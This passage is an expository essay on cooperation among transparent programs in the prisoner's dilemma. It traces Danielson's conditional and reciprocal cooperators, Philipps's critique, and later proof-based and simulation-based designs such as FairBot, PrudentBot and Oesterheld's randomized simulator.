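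Danielson had considered one such program, which he called *selfsame cooperation*, in his 1988 review. A selfsame cooperator cooperates only with players who are committed to selfsame cooperation with it. This rule is stricter than the reciprocal one and has some of the exclusiveness of J. V. Howard's MIRROR, but it checks for a shared commitment rather than an identical text.

Adding a selfsame cooperator to the field of four gives totals of 4 for the unconditional cooperator, 7 for the defector, 8 for the conditional cooperator, 9 for the reciprocal cooperator and 8 for the selfsame cooperator. The selfsame cooperator exploits the unconditional cooperator for 3 points and gets 2 from its copy. It gets only 1 from each of the other two conditional designs, which defect because it does and would have cooperated if it had. The reciprocal cooperator gains from its extra test because the test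 rejects only a player that can't retaliate, but the selfsame cooperator loses points here by also rejecting players that can.

The order changes again if more selfsame cooperators enter, even though the programs themselves stay the same. Each new one adds 2 points to a selfsame cooperator's score and 1 point to a reciprocal cooperator's. With two selfsame cooperators in the field, both designs score 10, and with three, the selfsame cooperators lead by 12 to 11.

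Danielson did not think reciprocal cooperation was best in every game either. In the same review, he recalled arguing for a version of conditional cooperation over reciprocal cooperation in Axelrod's repeated setting. He was also unsure how his designs would perform when players could only partly see each other. He thought finding out would take experiments like Axelrod's, with a central role for communication between players.

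Philipps questions whether exploiting the unwary is more rational even for a merchant. Bargaining takes time, and he cites Max Weber's account of American department stores, which prospered because customers could count on the lowest feasible price without bargaining. The scores in the tables don't reflect such effects. Nothing is deducted for running the second test, and a conditional cooperator that skipped it would catch up as soon as the test lowered the score of a program using it by more than *u*(T − R) per game.

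### The "moral monster" objection

Gauthier's *Moral Artifice* (1988) replied to three reviews, including Danielson's. According to Philipps, Gauthier responded to the reciprocal cooperator by calling such an agent a "moral monster". Danielson devoted a chapter of his book to this charge, titled "A Moral Monster?".

The objection arises because, in the payoff table, the unconditional cooperator gets 0 from both the defector and the reciprocal cooperator. Yet the defector is supposed to be the amoral player and the reciprocal cooperator an improved version of the moral one. A program that is moral only towards those who can retaliate seems to have kept only the profitable part of morality.

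As Philipps tells it, Danielson answered Gauthier with a moral argument about populations, though he could have replied that he was studying rationality and that names like "monster" were beside the point. In a society of conditional cooperators, the members cooperate with each other and with the unconditional cooperators among them, who prosper as a result. Straightforward maximizers prey on unconditional cooperators, so the conditional cooperators indirectly support the maximizers too. In a society of reciprocal cooperators, the unconditional cooperators would disappear, and the straightforward maximizers would then disappear too.

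Philipps compares this to a farmer who kills all the rabbits in his fields so that the foxes have nothing to eat, an example from Gauthier. He finds the argument realistic, because people use it in politics and law, but repellent once real people replace the rabbits. The reply also includes a factual claim, which one can check against the payoff table, about what happens to defectors when the cooperators around them stop tolerating unconditional cooperators.

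Take two societies. One has an unconditional cooperator, a defector and a conditional cooperator, and in the other a reciprocal cooperator takes the conditional cooperator's place. With games against copies, the totals are:

| | Society with a conditional cooperator | Society with a reciprocal cooperator |
|---|---|---|
| **Unconditional cooperator** | 4 | 2 |
| **Defector** | 5 | 5 |
| **Conditional or reciprocal cooperator** | 5 | 6 |

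The reciprocal cooperator's policy doesn't lower the defector's score. In either society, the defector gets 3 from its victim, 1 from its copy and 1 from the remaining player. Only the unconditional cooperator is harmed, losing half its score. If the tournament ended here, Danielson's reply would fail, because the reciprocal cooperator would have hurt the innocent party without making the guilty one worse off. At most, it would have outscored the defector, whereas the conditional cooperator only ties with it.

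The reply needs a further step in which players with low scores become rarer. Axelrod had a simple way to add this step, which he called an ecological projection. Danielson mentioned it in his 1988 review. Each type's share in the next round is its present share multiplied by its average score, scaled so that all the shares add up to one. Existing designs become more or less common, but no new ones appear.

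If each society starts with one third of each program, the shares of unconditional cooperators and defectors change as follows. These figures also come from the payoff table, not from Danielson's experiments.

| Round | Unconditional cooperators, among conditional cooperators | Defectors, among conditional cooperators | Unconditional cooperators, among reciprocal cooperators | Defectors, among reciprocal cooperators |
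|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 1 | 29% | 36% | 15% | 38% |
| 3 | 21% | 37% | 0.2% | 28% |
| 5 | 15% | 32% | under 0.1% | 11% |
| 10 | 11% | 9% | under 0.1% | 0.4% |

Danielson is right about the direction of the effect. Among conditional cooperators, the defectors increase for two rounds and still make up nearly a third of the population after five. Among reciprocal cooperators, they run out of players to exploit almost at once, and then earn 1 per game while their opponents earn close to 2. Their share falls below one per cent after nine rounds among reciprocal cooperators and after fifteen rounds among conditional cooperators.

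Defectors disappear in both societies, though tolerating unconditional cooperators delays this by a few rounds. At the end, unconditional cooperators make up about a ninth of the tolerant society, with no defectors left to exploit them, while none remain in the reciprocal society. Someone who shares Gauthier's reaction could fairly say that there was no need to eliminate the unconditional cooperators, because the defectors would have died out anyway.

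This doesn't depend on starting with equal thirds. As long as there are any defectors, conditional cooperators outscore unconditional ones, because they don't let defectors exploit them. Conditional cooperators therefore eventually outnumber unconditional ones, and from then on, by the formula above, they outscore the defectors too. If conditional cooperators are rare at the start, defectors may take over most of the population before this happens. A real population of a few dozen programs could lose its last conditional cooperator by then, which can't happen in a projection that allows arbitrarily small fractions of a player.

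Danielson's argument is stronger when we consider that a tolerant society can drift into a state in which defectors are able to return. Once the defectors have gone, conditional and unconditional cooperators all get 2 in every game, so unconditional cooperators could become more common by chance. A defector that then arrives gets 3 from each unconditional cooperator and 1 from everyone else. If unconditional cooperators are a fraction *u* of the population, the defector averages 1 + 2*u*, which is more than the residents' 2 when *u* is above one half.

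In a society of reciprocal cooperators, an unconditional cooperator gets 0 from nearly everyone and doesn't last. The number of potential victims therefore never grows, and a returning defector finds nobody to exploit. Here, reciprocal cooperators help prevent a future invasion by defectors rather than end a present one.

Even this protection is incomplete, because the reciprocal cooperator tolerates the conditional cooperator. When there are no unconditional cooperators, the two designs behave and score alike, so conditional cooperators can drift into the population. Unconditional cooperators can then survive longer among them, and defectors can exploit the unconditional cooperators. If supporting the defectors' victims is a reason for treating someone badly, it applies to conditional cooperators too, but the reciprocal cooperator cooperates with them and gets 2.

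Selfsame cooperation would close this gap. Danielson noted that the biologist John Maynard Smith had defended a rule of this kind as the only stable social contract. Its members cooperate, join in punishing any defection, and treat anyone who doesn't join in as a defector. Applied to transparent programs, the rule excludes the unconditional cooperator, which never punishes, and the conditional cooperator, which cooperates with the unconditional cooperator. The drawback, as we have seen, is that a lone selfsame cooperator forgoes the gains from cooperating with either of the other conditional designs.

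Other programs could also act on Gauthier's disapproval. Philipps describes a rule that defects against reciprocal cooperators and cooperates with everyone else, including unconditional defectors. He concedes that the rule looks unreasonable because it is so sweeping. He suggests that some rules might specialize in suppressing particular rules and depend on others for support.

A more careful version follows the conditional cooperator's rule, except that it always defects against reciprocal cooperators. If one enforcer of this kind joins the original four programs, the conditional cooperator and the reciprocal cooperator tie at 9, the enforcer scores 8, the defector 7 and the unconditional cooperator 6. With two enforcers, the conditional cooperator leads with 11, and the reciprocal cooperator and both enforcers score 10 each.

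In general, if *e* is the share of enforcers, the reciprocal cooperator's lead over the conditional cooperator becomes

*u*(T − R) − *e*(R − P).

With the usual payoffs, exploiting unconditional cooperators stops being profitable once enforcers outnumber the cooperators. But enforcers score one point less than the conditional cooperator for every reciprocal cooperator they meet, because they lose a cooperative partner by punishing it. Each program would therefore do better to leave the punishing to others, the problem that Maynard Smith's last clause addresses.

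## Why reciprocal cooperators have trouble recognizing one another

In the payoff tables, two reciprocal cooperators get 2 points each when they meet, but their rule alone does not guarantee this result. When both players follow the rule, each one's response depends on what it determines about the other.

Suppose Bill and Rose are both reciprocal cooperators, deciding whether to hand over their caps. Bill will hand his over only if Rose would hand hers over in return but would keep hers if he kept his. To find out what she would do, he reads her rule, which is the same as his with the roles reversed. Her choice therefore depends on how Bill would treat her, which is what he is trying to decide.

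Two outcomes are consistent with both rules. If each program classifies the other as passing the test, both cooperate, and each has returned the other's cooperation. If each classifies the other as failing, both defect, and there is no cooperation to return. The rule does not favor mutual cooperation, even though each program scores one point more from it than from mutual defection.

Two conditional cooperators face the same circularity, but they can easily avoid it. Each can test how the other would respond to a simple move of cooperation, as in Danielson's extended game, where the second player replies to a move already made. A conditional cooperator would respond by cooperating, so both pass the test and cooperate.

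This doesn't work for reciprocal cooperators. Suppose Bill asks what Rose would do if he handed over his cap unconditionally. She would keep both caps, because her rule is to exploit unconditional cooperators. She therefore fails his test, and he fails hers for the same reason.

The difficulty comes from an ambiguity in "if I cooperated", which can mean "if my rule led me to cooperate" or "if I cooperated regardless". The first reading makes the test circular, while the second gives it a definite result but makes two reciprocal cooperators always defect against each other.

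### Two approximations

Danielson got his conditional cooperator to play against its copy by having it inspect the other program's decision function instead of running it. The same repair for a reciprocal cooperator would add a clause in front of the two tests:

> Cooperate if the other player's decision function is the same as mine. Otherwise, cooperate only if the other player would answer cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection.

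When the program meets a copy of itself, the added clause breaks the circle in the same way as J. V. Howard's MIRROR does. The program still judges all other players by how they would behave.

The clause fits the reasoning behind reciprocal cooperation, because an author who includes it gets 2 from each copy instead of 1.

The program cannot recognize reciprocal cooperators whose code differs from its own. Two programmers who translate Danielson's rule separately will probably write different functions. When their programs meet, both will find no match and go on to the tests, where the circularity returns. The program also never establishes that its copy would punish defection, which was supposed to be the reason for cooperating.

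Another approximation, included here as an illustration and not one of Danielson's entrants, keeps the tests but uses stand-in programs to run them. The program cooperates if its opponent would cooperate with a conditional cooperator and defect against an unconditional defector. An unconditional cooperator fails because it cooperates with both. A copy of the program passes, as does any other program that treats the stand-ins the same way, however it is written.

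This version recognizes more partners, but an opponent can cheat it more easily by treating the stand-ins well and the program itself badly. The enforcer described earlier, which follows the conditional cooperator's rule except that it defects against reciprocal cooperators, would pass the test and then take 3 points, leaving the program with 0.

### Philipps's levels of rules

Philipps traces the problem to the structure of the rules. He ranks them by what they respond to, starting with plain moves at level zero. Each rule has to give one of two moves for every possible input, so the number of rules grows very quickly:

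| Level | What the rule responds to | Number of rules |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | 2 |
| 1 | The other player's move | 2² = 4 |
| 2 | The other player's first-level rule | 2⁴ = 16 |
| 3 | The other player's second-level rule | 2¹⁶ = 65,536 |

The number of fourth-level rules has nearly twenty thousand digits.

The conditional cooperator's rule is the first-level rule called "imitate" in Nigel Howard's hierarchy. Philipps also writes it out as a second-level rule, which makes it possible to compare it with the reciprocal cooperator's:

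| The other player's first-level rule | Answer to cooperation | Answer to defection | Conditional cooperator's move | Reciprocal cooperator's move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperate** | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate | Defect |
| **Imitate** | Cooperate | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| **Do the opposite** | Defect | Cooperate | Defect | Defect |
| **Always defect** | Defect | Defect | Defect | Defect |

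The conditional cooperator plays whatever the other player plays in response to cooperation. It needs no other information, so its rule fits on the first level.

The reciprocal cooperator's rule cannot be written at the first level. The reciprocal cooperator exploits an unconditional cooperator and cooperates with an imitator, but both of them answer cooperation with cooperation, so a rule based only on that answer must treat them alike. A rule based only on the answer to defection fails too, because it can't distinguish the imitator from the unconditional defector. The reciprocal cooperator needs both answers, which together make up the other player's whole first-level rule. Only four of the sixteen second-level rules are equivalent to first-level rules, and the reciprocal cooperator's is not one of them.

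Philipps remarks that rules from the second level up will seem moral or immoral because they respond to another player's rule rather than to what that player does. He has in mind a tradition, going back to Christian Thomasius and Kant, that distinguishes morality from law by its concern with inner conduct. Even the "moral monster" passes moral judgments in this sense.

### Distrust between equals

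When a reciprocal cooperator meets a conditional cooperator, the levels determine the result. The reciprocal cooperator finds "imitate" in its table and cooperates, and the conditional cooperator then cooperates too.

When two reciprocal cooperators meet, neither can find the other in its table, because the table has rows only for first-level rules. We could force a result by testing how a reciprocal cooperator responds to players who cooperate or defect unconditionally. It defects against both. Those responses match the last row of the table, so each reciprocal cooperator would misclassify the other as an unconditional defector.

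Philipps reaches the same result without the table. He argues that neither player can safely cooperate first, because the other would exploit it, and that this readiness to exploit gives each good reason to distrust the other. He therefore questions whether Danielson's rule is more rational than Gauthier's. Players who deliberately pass up some chances to exploit others can establish trust, which may benefit them more than taking those chances would have.

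This argument is incomplete for transparent players. If Bill hands over his cap first, and Rose can read his rule as well as see his move, she can see that he would have kept the cap if she had been going to keep hers. His cooperation was conditional, so her reason for exploiting unconditional cooperators doesn't apply to him. Distrust is justified if the players respond only to moves, or if they take every first move to be unconditional. Danielson's players can also read each other's rules, but in the simultaneous game nobody moves first, and reading the rules leads them back into the circle, where cooperation and defection are both consistent.

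Philipps says that the result can sometimes be determined even when neither player is on a higher level than the other, but that undecided cases become more common as both players move up. At the first level, 4 of the 16 possible pairings (25 per cent) are undecided, including the pairing of two imitators, which Philipps considers harmless. At the second level, 148 of the 256 pairings (58 per cent) are undecided. In 144 of these, both players use one of the twelve new rules, so each needs the other to use a first-level rule, and neither does. The other four carry over from the first level.

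### Philipps's default rule

Philipps suggests settling these cases with a default rule taken from law, morality or common sense. He first considers Kant's categorical imperative, the principle that one should act only on a rule that one could will everybody to follow. He thinks it would take a lot of work to apply, and he doubts that it would favour cooperation. If the principle only demands consistency, two prisoners who both defect are as consistent as two who both cooperate. The defectors spend longer in prison, but that is not a contradiction. Hegel made a similar objection to Kant's example of a trustee who keeps money left in his care.

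Philipps chooses a more modest principle, "birds of a feather flock together", which is morally ambiguous but easy to formalize. He calls it typical of professional ethics and quotes a harsher German proverb, "one crow does not peck out another's eye". He finds the principle realistic even for players who mostly defect, since crooks too have some honour.

Under the default rule, two players cooperate if they follow the same rule and that rule does not determine their moves. Two reciprocal cooperators then get 2 points each. Unconditional defectors still defect against each other, because their rule already determines their moves.

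In Philipps's scheme, two rules are the same if their tables are the same. Comparing tables is better than comparing texts because differences in spacing and variable names don't matter. The tables are also short, so a player can easily check whether they match. Danielson's players, however, are programs, and computability theory shows that no general procedure can determine, for every pair of programs, whether they always behave alike. A programmer therefore has to settle for a narrower test of sameness, such as matching the text of a function.

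The default rule also applies only when the two rules are identical. It settles 14 of the 148 undecided pairings at the second level and leaves 134. One of the remaining pairings is between the reciprocal cooperator and a rule that differs from it only by also cooperating with players who do the opposite of what the other player does. Hardly anyone would enter such a player in a prisoner's dilemma tournament, so the two rules would almost always behave alike there. Yet the default rule doesn't make them cooperate with each other.

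One could extend the default to rules that are nearly the same, but would then have to decide how similar they must be. The same question arose about texts with Nakayama's kinship-recognizing program.

### Why there is no single reciprocal cooperator

A diagonal argument associated with Danielson's later work leads to a stronger conclusion, that no single reciprocal strategy exists. The argument is linked to "From Rational to Robust", a talk he gave at a symposium on rational agency at MIT in November 1995. Danielson's *Curriculum Vitae* (2016) lists the talk but gives no published version, so the argument below is a reconstruction from the definition of reciprocal cooperation and may differ in form from his own.

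Diagonal arguments go back to the mathematician Georg Cantor, who proved that certain lists must be incomplete by constructing an item that differs from every entry. For any given reciprocal cooperator, the same kind of construction produces an opponent that the cooperator will misjudge.

Let R be a program that someone has written to be a reciprocal cooperator, and suppose that it always produces a move. We can then write another program, the spoiler, that contains a copy of R. The spoiler can also reconstruct its own text, using the kind of quotation that MIRROR uses. Before it plays anyone, it runs its copy of R to find out how R would move against the spoiler. It then does one of two things:

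- If R would cooperate, the spoiler cooperates with every opponent, whatever that opponent does.
- If R would defect, the spoiler runs its actual opponent's program and copies the resulting move.

In the first case the spoiler always cooperates, so R should have defected. R gets 2 points and could have had 3. In the second case the spoiler matches the other player's move, so R should have cooperated. R gets 1 point, while a program that cooperated with the spoiler would have got 2.

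R can't avoid this by simulating the spoiler, because the spoiler would simulate R in turn and R would never produce a move, although we assumed that it always does. R's programmer could add a line to handle this spoiler, but the result would be a new program, for which we could write a new spoiler. Programmers can therefore write any number of reciprocal cooperators that handle some opponents correctly, but none that handles them all.

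The argument doesn't show that such failures are common. The spoiler is a contrived opponent, written to target a particular program, and a program might play in many tournaments without meeting one. The argument also applies to conditional cooperators. If the spoiler always defects when its copy of the program would cooperate, a program meant to be a conditional cooperator will also be wrong in both cases and can get a payoff of 0.

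Conditional cooperators are better than reciprocal cooperators at cooperating with slightly different versions of themselves. They can fall back on the bare-move test, and any two programs that pass it will cooperate with each other, however they were written. Reciprocal cooperators fail that test, so each needs a special way of recognizing the others, and programmers who work separately may choose different ways.

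### When reciprocal cooperators disagree

Suppose a large population consists only of reciprocal cooperators, divided equally among several versions. Each version recognizes its own copies and defects against the rest. With two versions, a player meets a copy of itself half the time and averages 1.5 points per game. With ten versions, it averages 1.1, only slightly more than the 1 point it would average in a population of unconditional defectors.

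A conditional cooperator that joined this population would average 2, because every version of the reciprocal cooperator can detect that the newcomer returns cooperation and punishes defection. The reciprocal cooperators would thus cooperate with a player that cooperates with unconditional cooperators, but defect against players whose policies are nearly identical to their own.

This changes the earlier comparison between the two designs. Let *u* again be the share of unconditional cooperators in the population, and let *x* be the share of reciprocal cooperators that a given reciprocal cooperator fails to recognize, and that fail to recognize it. It still gains *u*(T − R) by exploiting unconditional cooperators, but now loses R − P in each game against an unrecognized reciprocal cooperator. Its average lead over a conditional cooperator is therefore

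*u*(T − R) − *x*(R − P).

With the usual payoffs this is *u* − *x*. If a tenth of the population are unconditional cooperators and a fifth are unrecognized reciprocal cooperators, the reciprocal cooperator scores a tenth of a point less per game than the conditional one. Exploiting the unconditional cooperators widens this gap over time, because they become rarer while the unrecognized reciprocal cooperators remain.

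One reciprocal cooperator can even exploit another, which leaves the victim worse off than mutual defection would. Suppose the program that tests its opponents on stand-ins meets a more elaborate reciprocal cooperator, which works out how its actual opponent would respond. The elaborate program treats both stand-ins correctly, so the simpler one will cooperate with it. But the elaborate program can also work out that the simpler one would cooperate even if defected against, because the simpler one checks only how its opponent treats the stand-ins. The reciprocal rule allows a player to exploit an opponent that doesn't answer defection with defection. The elaborate program therefore defects and gets 3, for the same reason that it exploits an unconditional cooperator.

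In *Competition among cooperators* (2002), Danielson let programs with reciprocal mechanisms compete in populations. He reports that hierarchies formed as some cooperators exploited others, and concludes that reciprocity is necessary but not sufficient for the best possible cooperation.

Philipps had already argued in 1994 that rationality and morality cannot be matched once and for all, because a player can always move to a higher level of reflection, where the two diverge again. He presented this as a hypothesis and thought that a formal proof would be an important philosophical insight. The diagonal argument provides part of that proof by showing that for every reciprocal cooperator there can be another that does better against some opponent. It does not show that switching to the more elaborate program is always worthwhile, because that depends on how often such opponents appear and how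 much extra reasoning the program requires.

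## Later programs that cooperate by proof or by simulation

J. V. Howard's MIRROR avoids the regress of mutual simulation by comparing its opponent's text with its own, but two such programs defect against each other if their texts differ by even a few spaces. Researchers after Danielson wanted programs that respond to behaviour, as his do, but always reach a move. Most had their programs search for a proof of what the opponent will do. One later design instead simulates its opponent and uses chance to stop the regress.

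### Program equilibrium

In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz used game theory to describe the contest between transparent programs. Two players each submit a program, and each program reads the other's code before choosing a move. A *program equilibrium* is a pair of programs such that neither player could gain by submitting a different one. It is a Nash equilibrium of a game in which the players choose programs instead of moves.

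Tennenholtz's example works like MIRROR. If both authors submit it, each gets 2. If only one submits it, it defects, and the other author gets at most 1. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium among programs, though it is not one in the ordinary dilemma. In episode 49 of the podcast AXRP (Filan 2026), Caspar Oesterheld, a PhD student at Carnegie Mellon University, said that people had reinvented this setting about three times since 1984 and that the early papers all found this same program.

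The threat of defection can also support any other outcome in which both players average at least the 1 point they would get from mutual defection. For example, one player's program might always cooperate while the other's cooperates 60 per cent of the time. The first player then averages 1.2 points and the second 2.4. The first player can't do better by switching to another program, because the second player's program would always defect against it.

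In the prisoner's dilemma, program equilibrium makes stable cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, note that two unconditional defectors are also a program equilibrium. The definition also allows fragile pairs, such as two copies of MIRROR. Oesterheld told Filan that researchers share an intuitive idea of robustness here but usually don't define it formally.

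Duclaux and colleagues also prove that partial transparency can fail to support cooperation. If each author could swap in a program that looks the same to the opponent but makes whatever move the author likes, the only outcome of a program equilibrium without randomization is mutual defection, as in the ordinary dilemma. Cooperation depends on the opponent seeing the parts of the code that determine the move, however much of the other code is visible.

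### FairBot and Löb's theorem

Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, replaced the comparison of texts with a search for proofs. They developed the idea at a workshop that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute held in Berkeley in April 2013. Their basic program, FairBot, has this rule:

> Cooperate if there is a proof that the other program cooperates with FairBot. Otherwise, defect.

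The proofs use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Since a number can encode a program's text, a claim about what a program does can be written as a claim about numbers. If Peano arithmetic proves only true statements, no program can exploit FairBot, because FairBot cooperates only when Peano arithmetic proves that its opponent will cooperate with it.

FairBot easily finds a proof that an unconditional cooperator cooperates, and there is no such proof for an unconditional defector. Vladimir Slepnev proved that two FairBots cooperate with each other, using a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. This result is not obvious, because each FairBot cooperates only if it can prove that the other does. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection after two failed searches both look consistent with that rule, as cooperation and defection did for two reciprocal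 cooperators.

Löb showed that arithmetic can prove a statement of the form "if P is provable, then P is true" only when it can also prove P. *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that taking P to be a contradiction in this result, known as Löb's theorem, gives Gödel's second incompleteness theorem: if arithmetic could prove its own consistency, it would also prove a contradiction.

The argument for two FairBots, which may be written differently, goes as follows:

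1. Let A be the statement that FairBot 1 cooperates, and B the statement that FairBot 2 cooperates.
2. By FairBot 2's rule, B is true if A is provable. By FairBot 1's rule, A is true if B is provable.
3. A proof of "A and B" would give a proof of each. So if "A and B" is provable, then "A and B" is true.
4. Arithmetic can prove step 3 from the code of the two programs. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove "A and B".
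5. Each program finds a proof that the other cooperates, so both cooperate.

The proof of Löb's theorem shows how step 4 works. It uses a sentence that refers to itself, built in much the same way as MIRROR's description of its own text. Let L be the sentence "If L is provable, then both FairBots cooperate."

Suppose that L is provable. Arithmetic can then prove that L is provable, since checking a proof is a finite calculation. From this and L, it can prove that both FairBots cooperate, and by step 3 they do. So if L is provable, both FairBots cooperate. This statement is L itself, so we have proved L. L is therefore provable, and both FairBots cooperate.

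This proof is finite because L replaces the endless chain of predictions that the programs would otherwise make about each other's predictions.

The argument does not depend on the payoffs, and Oesterheld pointed out to Filan that "cooperate" and "defect" are only labels in it. By the same reasoning, a program that defects if it can prove that its opponent defects, and otherwise cooperates, will defect against a copy of itself. Two such programs get 1 point each, so the designer has to choose the right statement for the program to try to prove.

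### PrudentBot's second test

FairBot cooperates with unconditional cooperators and gets 2 when it could have had 3. Barasz and colleagues regard this as its main fault, and they designed PrudentBot to correct it:

> Cooperate if there is a proof that the other program cooperates with PrudentBot, and a proof that it defects against an unconditional defector. Otherwise, defect.

The proof for the second test may use one extra axiom, that Peano arithmetic is consistent. PrudentBot needs this axiom to test FairBot, for example. FairBot defects against an unconditional defector because there is no proof that the defector cooperates. Showing that no such proof exists requires assuming that arithmetic doesn't prove contradictions, and by Gödel's theorem arithmetic can't prove this about itself. Without the extra axiom, PrudentBot would not cooperate even with a copy of itself.

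With the axiom, each of two PrudentBots can prove that the other defects against an unconditional defector. That proof doesn't depend on how the two treat each other, so it isn't circular. Like two FairBots, each then needs only a proof that the other cooperates with it, and Löb's theorem provides one. PrudentBot also cooperates with FairBot, and no opponent can exploit it.

Barasz and colleagues defend exploiting unconditional cooperators with the example of a person with a cold who must decide whether to go out. The virus could have mutated into something much worse, so one could say it cooperated, but nobody thinks the person should return the favour by infecting their friends. The example shows that a sensible agent need not cooperate with everything that happens to benefit it. But it doesn't answer Gauthier's "moral monster" objection, which was about players who, unlike a virus, can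 be wronged.

Oesterheld gave Filan a reason, not based on sympathy, for cooperating with unconditional cooperators. An author might choose at random between an unconditional cooperator and a program that cooperates only with those that cooperate with the unconditional cooperator. With the usual payoffs, an opponent that exploits the unconditional cooperator gains 1 point against it but loses 2 against the other program. Exploitation therefore raises the opponent's expected score only if the author is more than twice as likely to choose the unconditional cooperator. In Danielson's tournament, no program punished others for how they treated unconditional cooperators.

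### Programs with limited searches

FairBot as described so far can't run on a computer, because it may have to search through infinitely many proofs before it can defect. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) limits each program to proofs of at most *k* characters. If a program finds no proof within that limit, it defects, so it always reaches a move.

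The two programs seem certain to defect. Each appears to need a proof about the other's search for a proof, which is itself about the first one's search, and so on until both reach their search limit. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the programs would do, and all of them either guessed wrongly or gave an invalid argument for the right answer.

He proved that two copies cooperate once *k* is large enough. Very roughly, this is because a proof about a program with limit *k* has to mention *k*, but writing the number takes few characters. A limit of 10¹⁰⁰ characters, for example, takes only 101 digits to write. The length of the required proof grows roughly with the number of digits in *k*, while the space available grows with *k* itself. The proof fits once *k* passes some threshold, below which both programs may defect.

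Critch calls a program fair if it cooperates whenever it finds a proof that its opponent will, allowing longer proofs for opponents with longer code. Any two fair programs cooperate with each other, even if their code and proof-length limits differ, as long as both limits are above a threshold that depends on the pair.

A program that searches only for proofs up to a fixed length can still take too long to run. If it tries every possible text, each additional character multiplies the work by the number of available symbols. Barasz and colleagues acknowledge that even the finite versions of their agents might need impossibly long computations. Critch's theorem therefore shows that finite programs can cooperate by proof, but not that anyone could run them in a tournament.

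Critch also considers the objection that a FairBot should defect once it has found its proof that the other program will cooperate. If two FairBots run on separate computers and print their moves at the same moment, one's move can no longer affect the other's at that point, so it seems that defecting would earn it 3. MacIntosh made a similar objection about agents who could drop a disposition after it had won them someone's cooperation. Critch replies that no program can ever get 3 from a FairBot. A program written to defect at the last moment would be a different program, and FairBot would find no proof that it cooperates.

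Duclaux and colleagues have since written out the theory of these bounded programs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof. They confirm that two bounded FairBots cooperate and that the pair is a program equilibrium.

### How they compare with Danielson's cooperators

Neither Barasz and colleagues nor Critch cites Danielson. The following comparison is based on the programs' definitions, not on a claim in any of these works.

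| Opponent | Conditional cooperator | FairBot | Reciprocal cooperator | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Unconditional cooperator** | Cooperate | Cooperate | Defect | Defect |
| **Unconditional defector** | Defect | Defect | Defect | Defect |
| **Exact copy** | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate, if the author adds a clause for copies | Cooperate |
| **Same design, different code** | Cooperate | Cooperate | The rule leaves it open | Cooperate |

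If FairBot and PrudentBot replaced the conditional and reciprocal cooperators in the earlier field of four, every total would stay the same. FairBot would score 7 and PrudentBot 8.

The last row of the table shows where PrudentBot improves on Danielson's design. The tests of two reciprocal cooperators refer back to each other. PrudentBot instead checks how its opponent treats an unconditional defector, a question with a definite answer, and relies on Löb's theorem to resolve the remaining circularity.

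A theorem by Barasz and colleagues shows that some such reference to a third party is necessary. The theorem covers agents that act only on what they can prove about the opponent's move against them. Any such agent that provably cooperates with FairBot must also cooperate with unconditional cooperators, because both provably cooperate with it and it cannot tell them apart. Philipps's tables led to a similar conclusion about first-level rules.

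PrudentBot checks whether its opponent punishes an unconditional defector, whereas Danielson's reciprocal cooperator checks whether the opponent would punish the reciprocal cooperator's own defection. The difference matters against JustBot, a program Barasz and colleagues describe, which cooperates with exactly those programs that provably cooperate with FairBot. JustBot therefore cooperates with PrudentBot and defects against unconditional defectors, so PrudentBot cooperates with it and gets 2. But JustBot never checks how its opponent treats JustBot. A program that cooperated with FairBot and defected against JustBot would get 3, and a program following the reciprocal cooperator's rule would do this.

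FairBot checks only whether the other program does cooperate, while the conditional cooperator checks whether it would cooperate "if I cooperated". The two tests give different results when FairBot meets the program that Duclaux and colleagues call CupodBot ("Cooperate Unless Proof of Defection"). CupodBot defects if it finds a proof that its opponent defects, and otherwise cooperates.

Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell had left the result of this pairing open in 2022. Duclaux and colleagues settled it by observing that swapping "cooperate" and "defect" turns FairBot's code into CupodBot's. The same swap turns any proof FairBot is looking for into an equally long proof that CupodBot is looking for, so with the same length limit, either both programs find a proof or neither does. If both did, FairBot would cooperate and CupodBot would defect, which would contradict FairBot's proof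 that CupodBot cooperates. So neither finds a proof, and FairBot defects and gets 3 while CupodBot cooperates and gets 0.

A conditional cooperator that tested CupodBot's response to a bare move of cooperation would find that CupodBot cooperates. It would then cooperate too, and both would get 2. Gauthier's constrained maximizer would treat CupodBot as a partner, but FairBot exploits it simply because FairBot can't prove that CupodBot will cooperate.

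The diagonal argument from the previous section also applies to these programs. Suppose we build the spoiler around a copy of PrudentBot with a limit on its proofs. PrudentBot cooperates only if it has proved that the spoiler defects against unconditional defectors. But if PrudentBot cooperated, the spoiler would cooperate with everyone, so PrudentBot would have proved something false. If its proofs are sound, PrudentBot therefore defects. The spoiler copies this move and both get 1, although PrudentBot could have got 2 by cooperating. This is a mistake, but PrudentBot never gets 0, because it needs a proof before it cooperates.

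Barasz and colleagues found no useful sense in which PrudentBot is the best possible program. For any program, someone can write an opponent that cooperates with every program except that one. They also describe TrollBot, which cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with unconditional defectors. TrollBot would defect against PrudentBot because PrudentBot protects itself from exploitation by defecting against unconditional defectors. They think a program like PrudentBot may be good enough in practice, since they do not expect a TrollBot to arise naturally.

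### A simulation that stops by chance

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, went back to the simple idea of running the opponent's program. He added a small probability, written ε, of cooperating without looking at the opponent at all:

> With probability ε, cooperate. Otherwise, run the other program against this one and copy its move.

When two copies meet, one usually runs the other, which usually runs the first again, and so on. Each level has a chance ε of stopping, so the chance that the simulation is still going after *n* levels is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero. If ε is 0.1, the chance is about 35 per cent after ten levels and half a per cent after fifty, and the average number of simulations is (1 − ε)/ε, or nine. The copy that stops the process cooperates, and every level above it copies that move, so both programs cooperate.

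Suppose an author considers submitting an unconditional defector against this program, again with ε at 0.1. The simulating program cooperates a tenth of the time and otherwise copies the defection. The defector's expected payoff is

0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.2.

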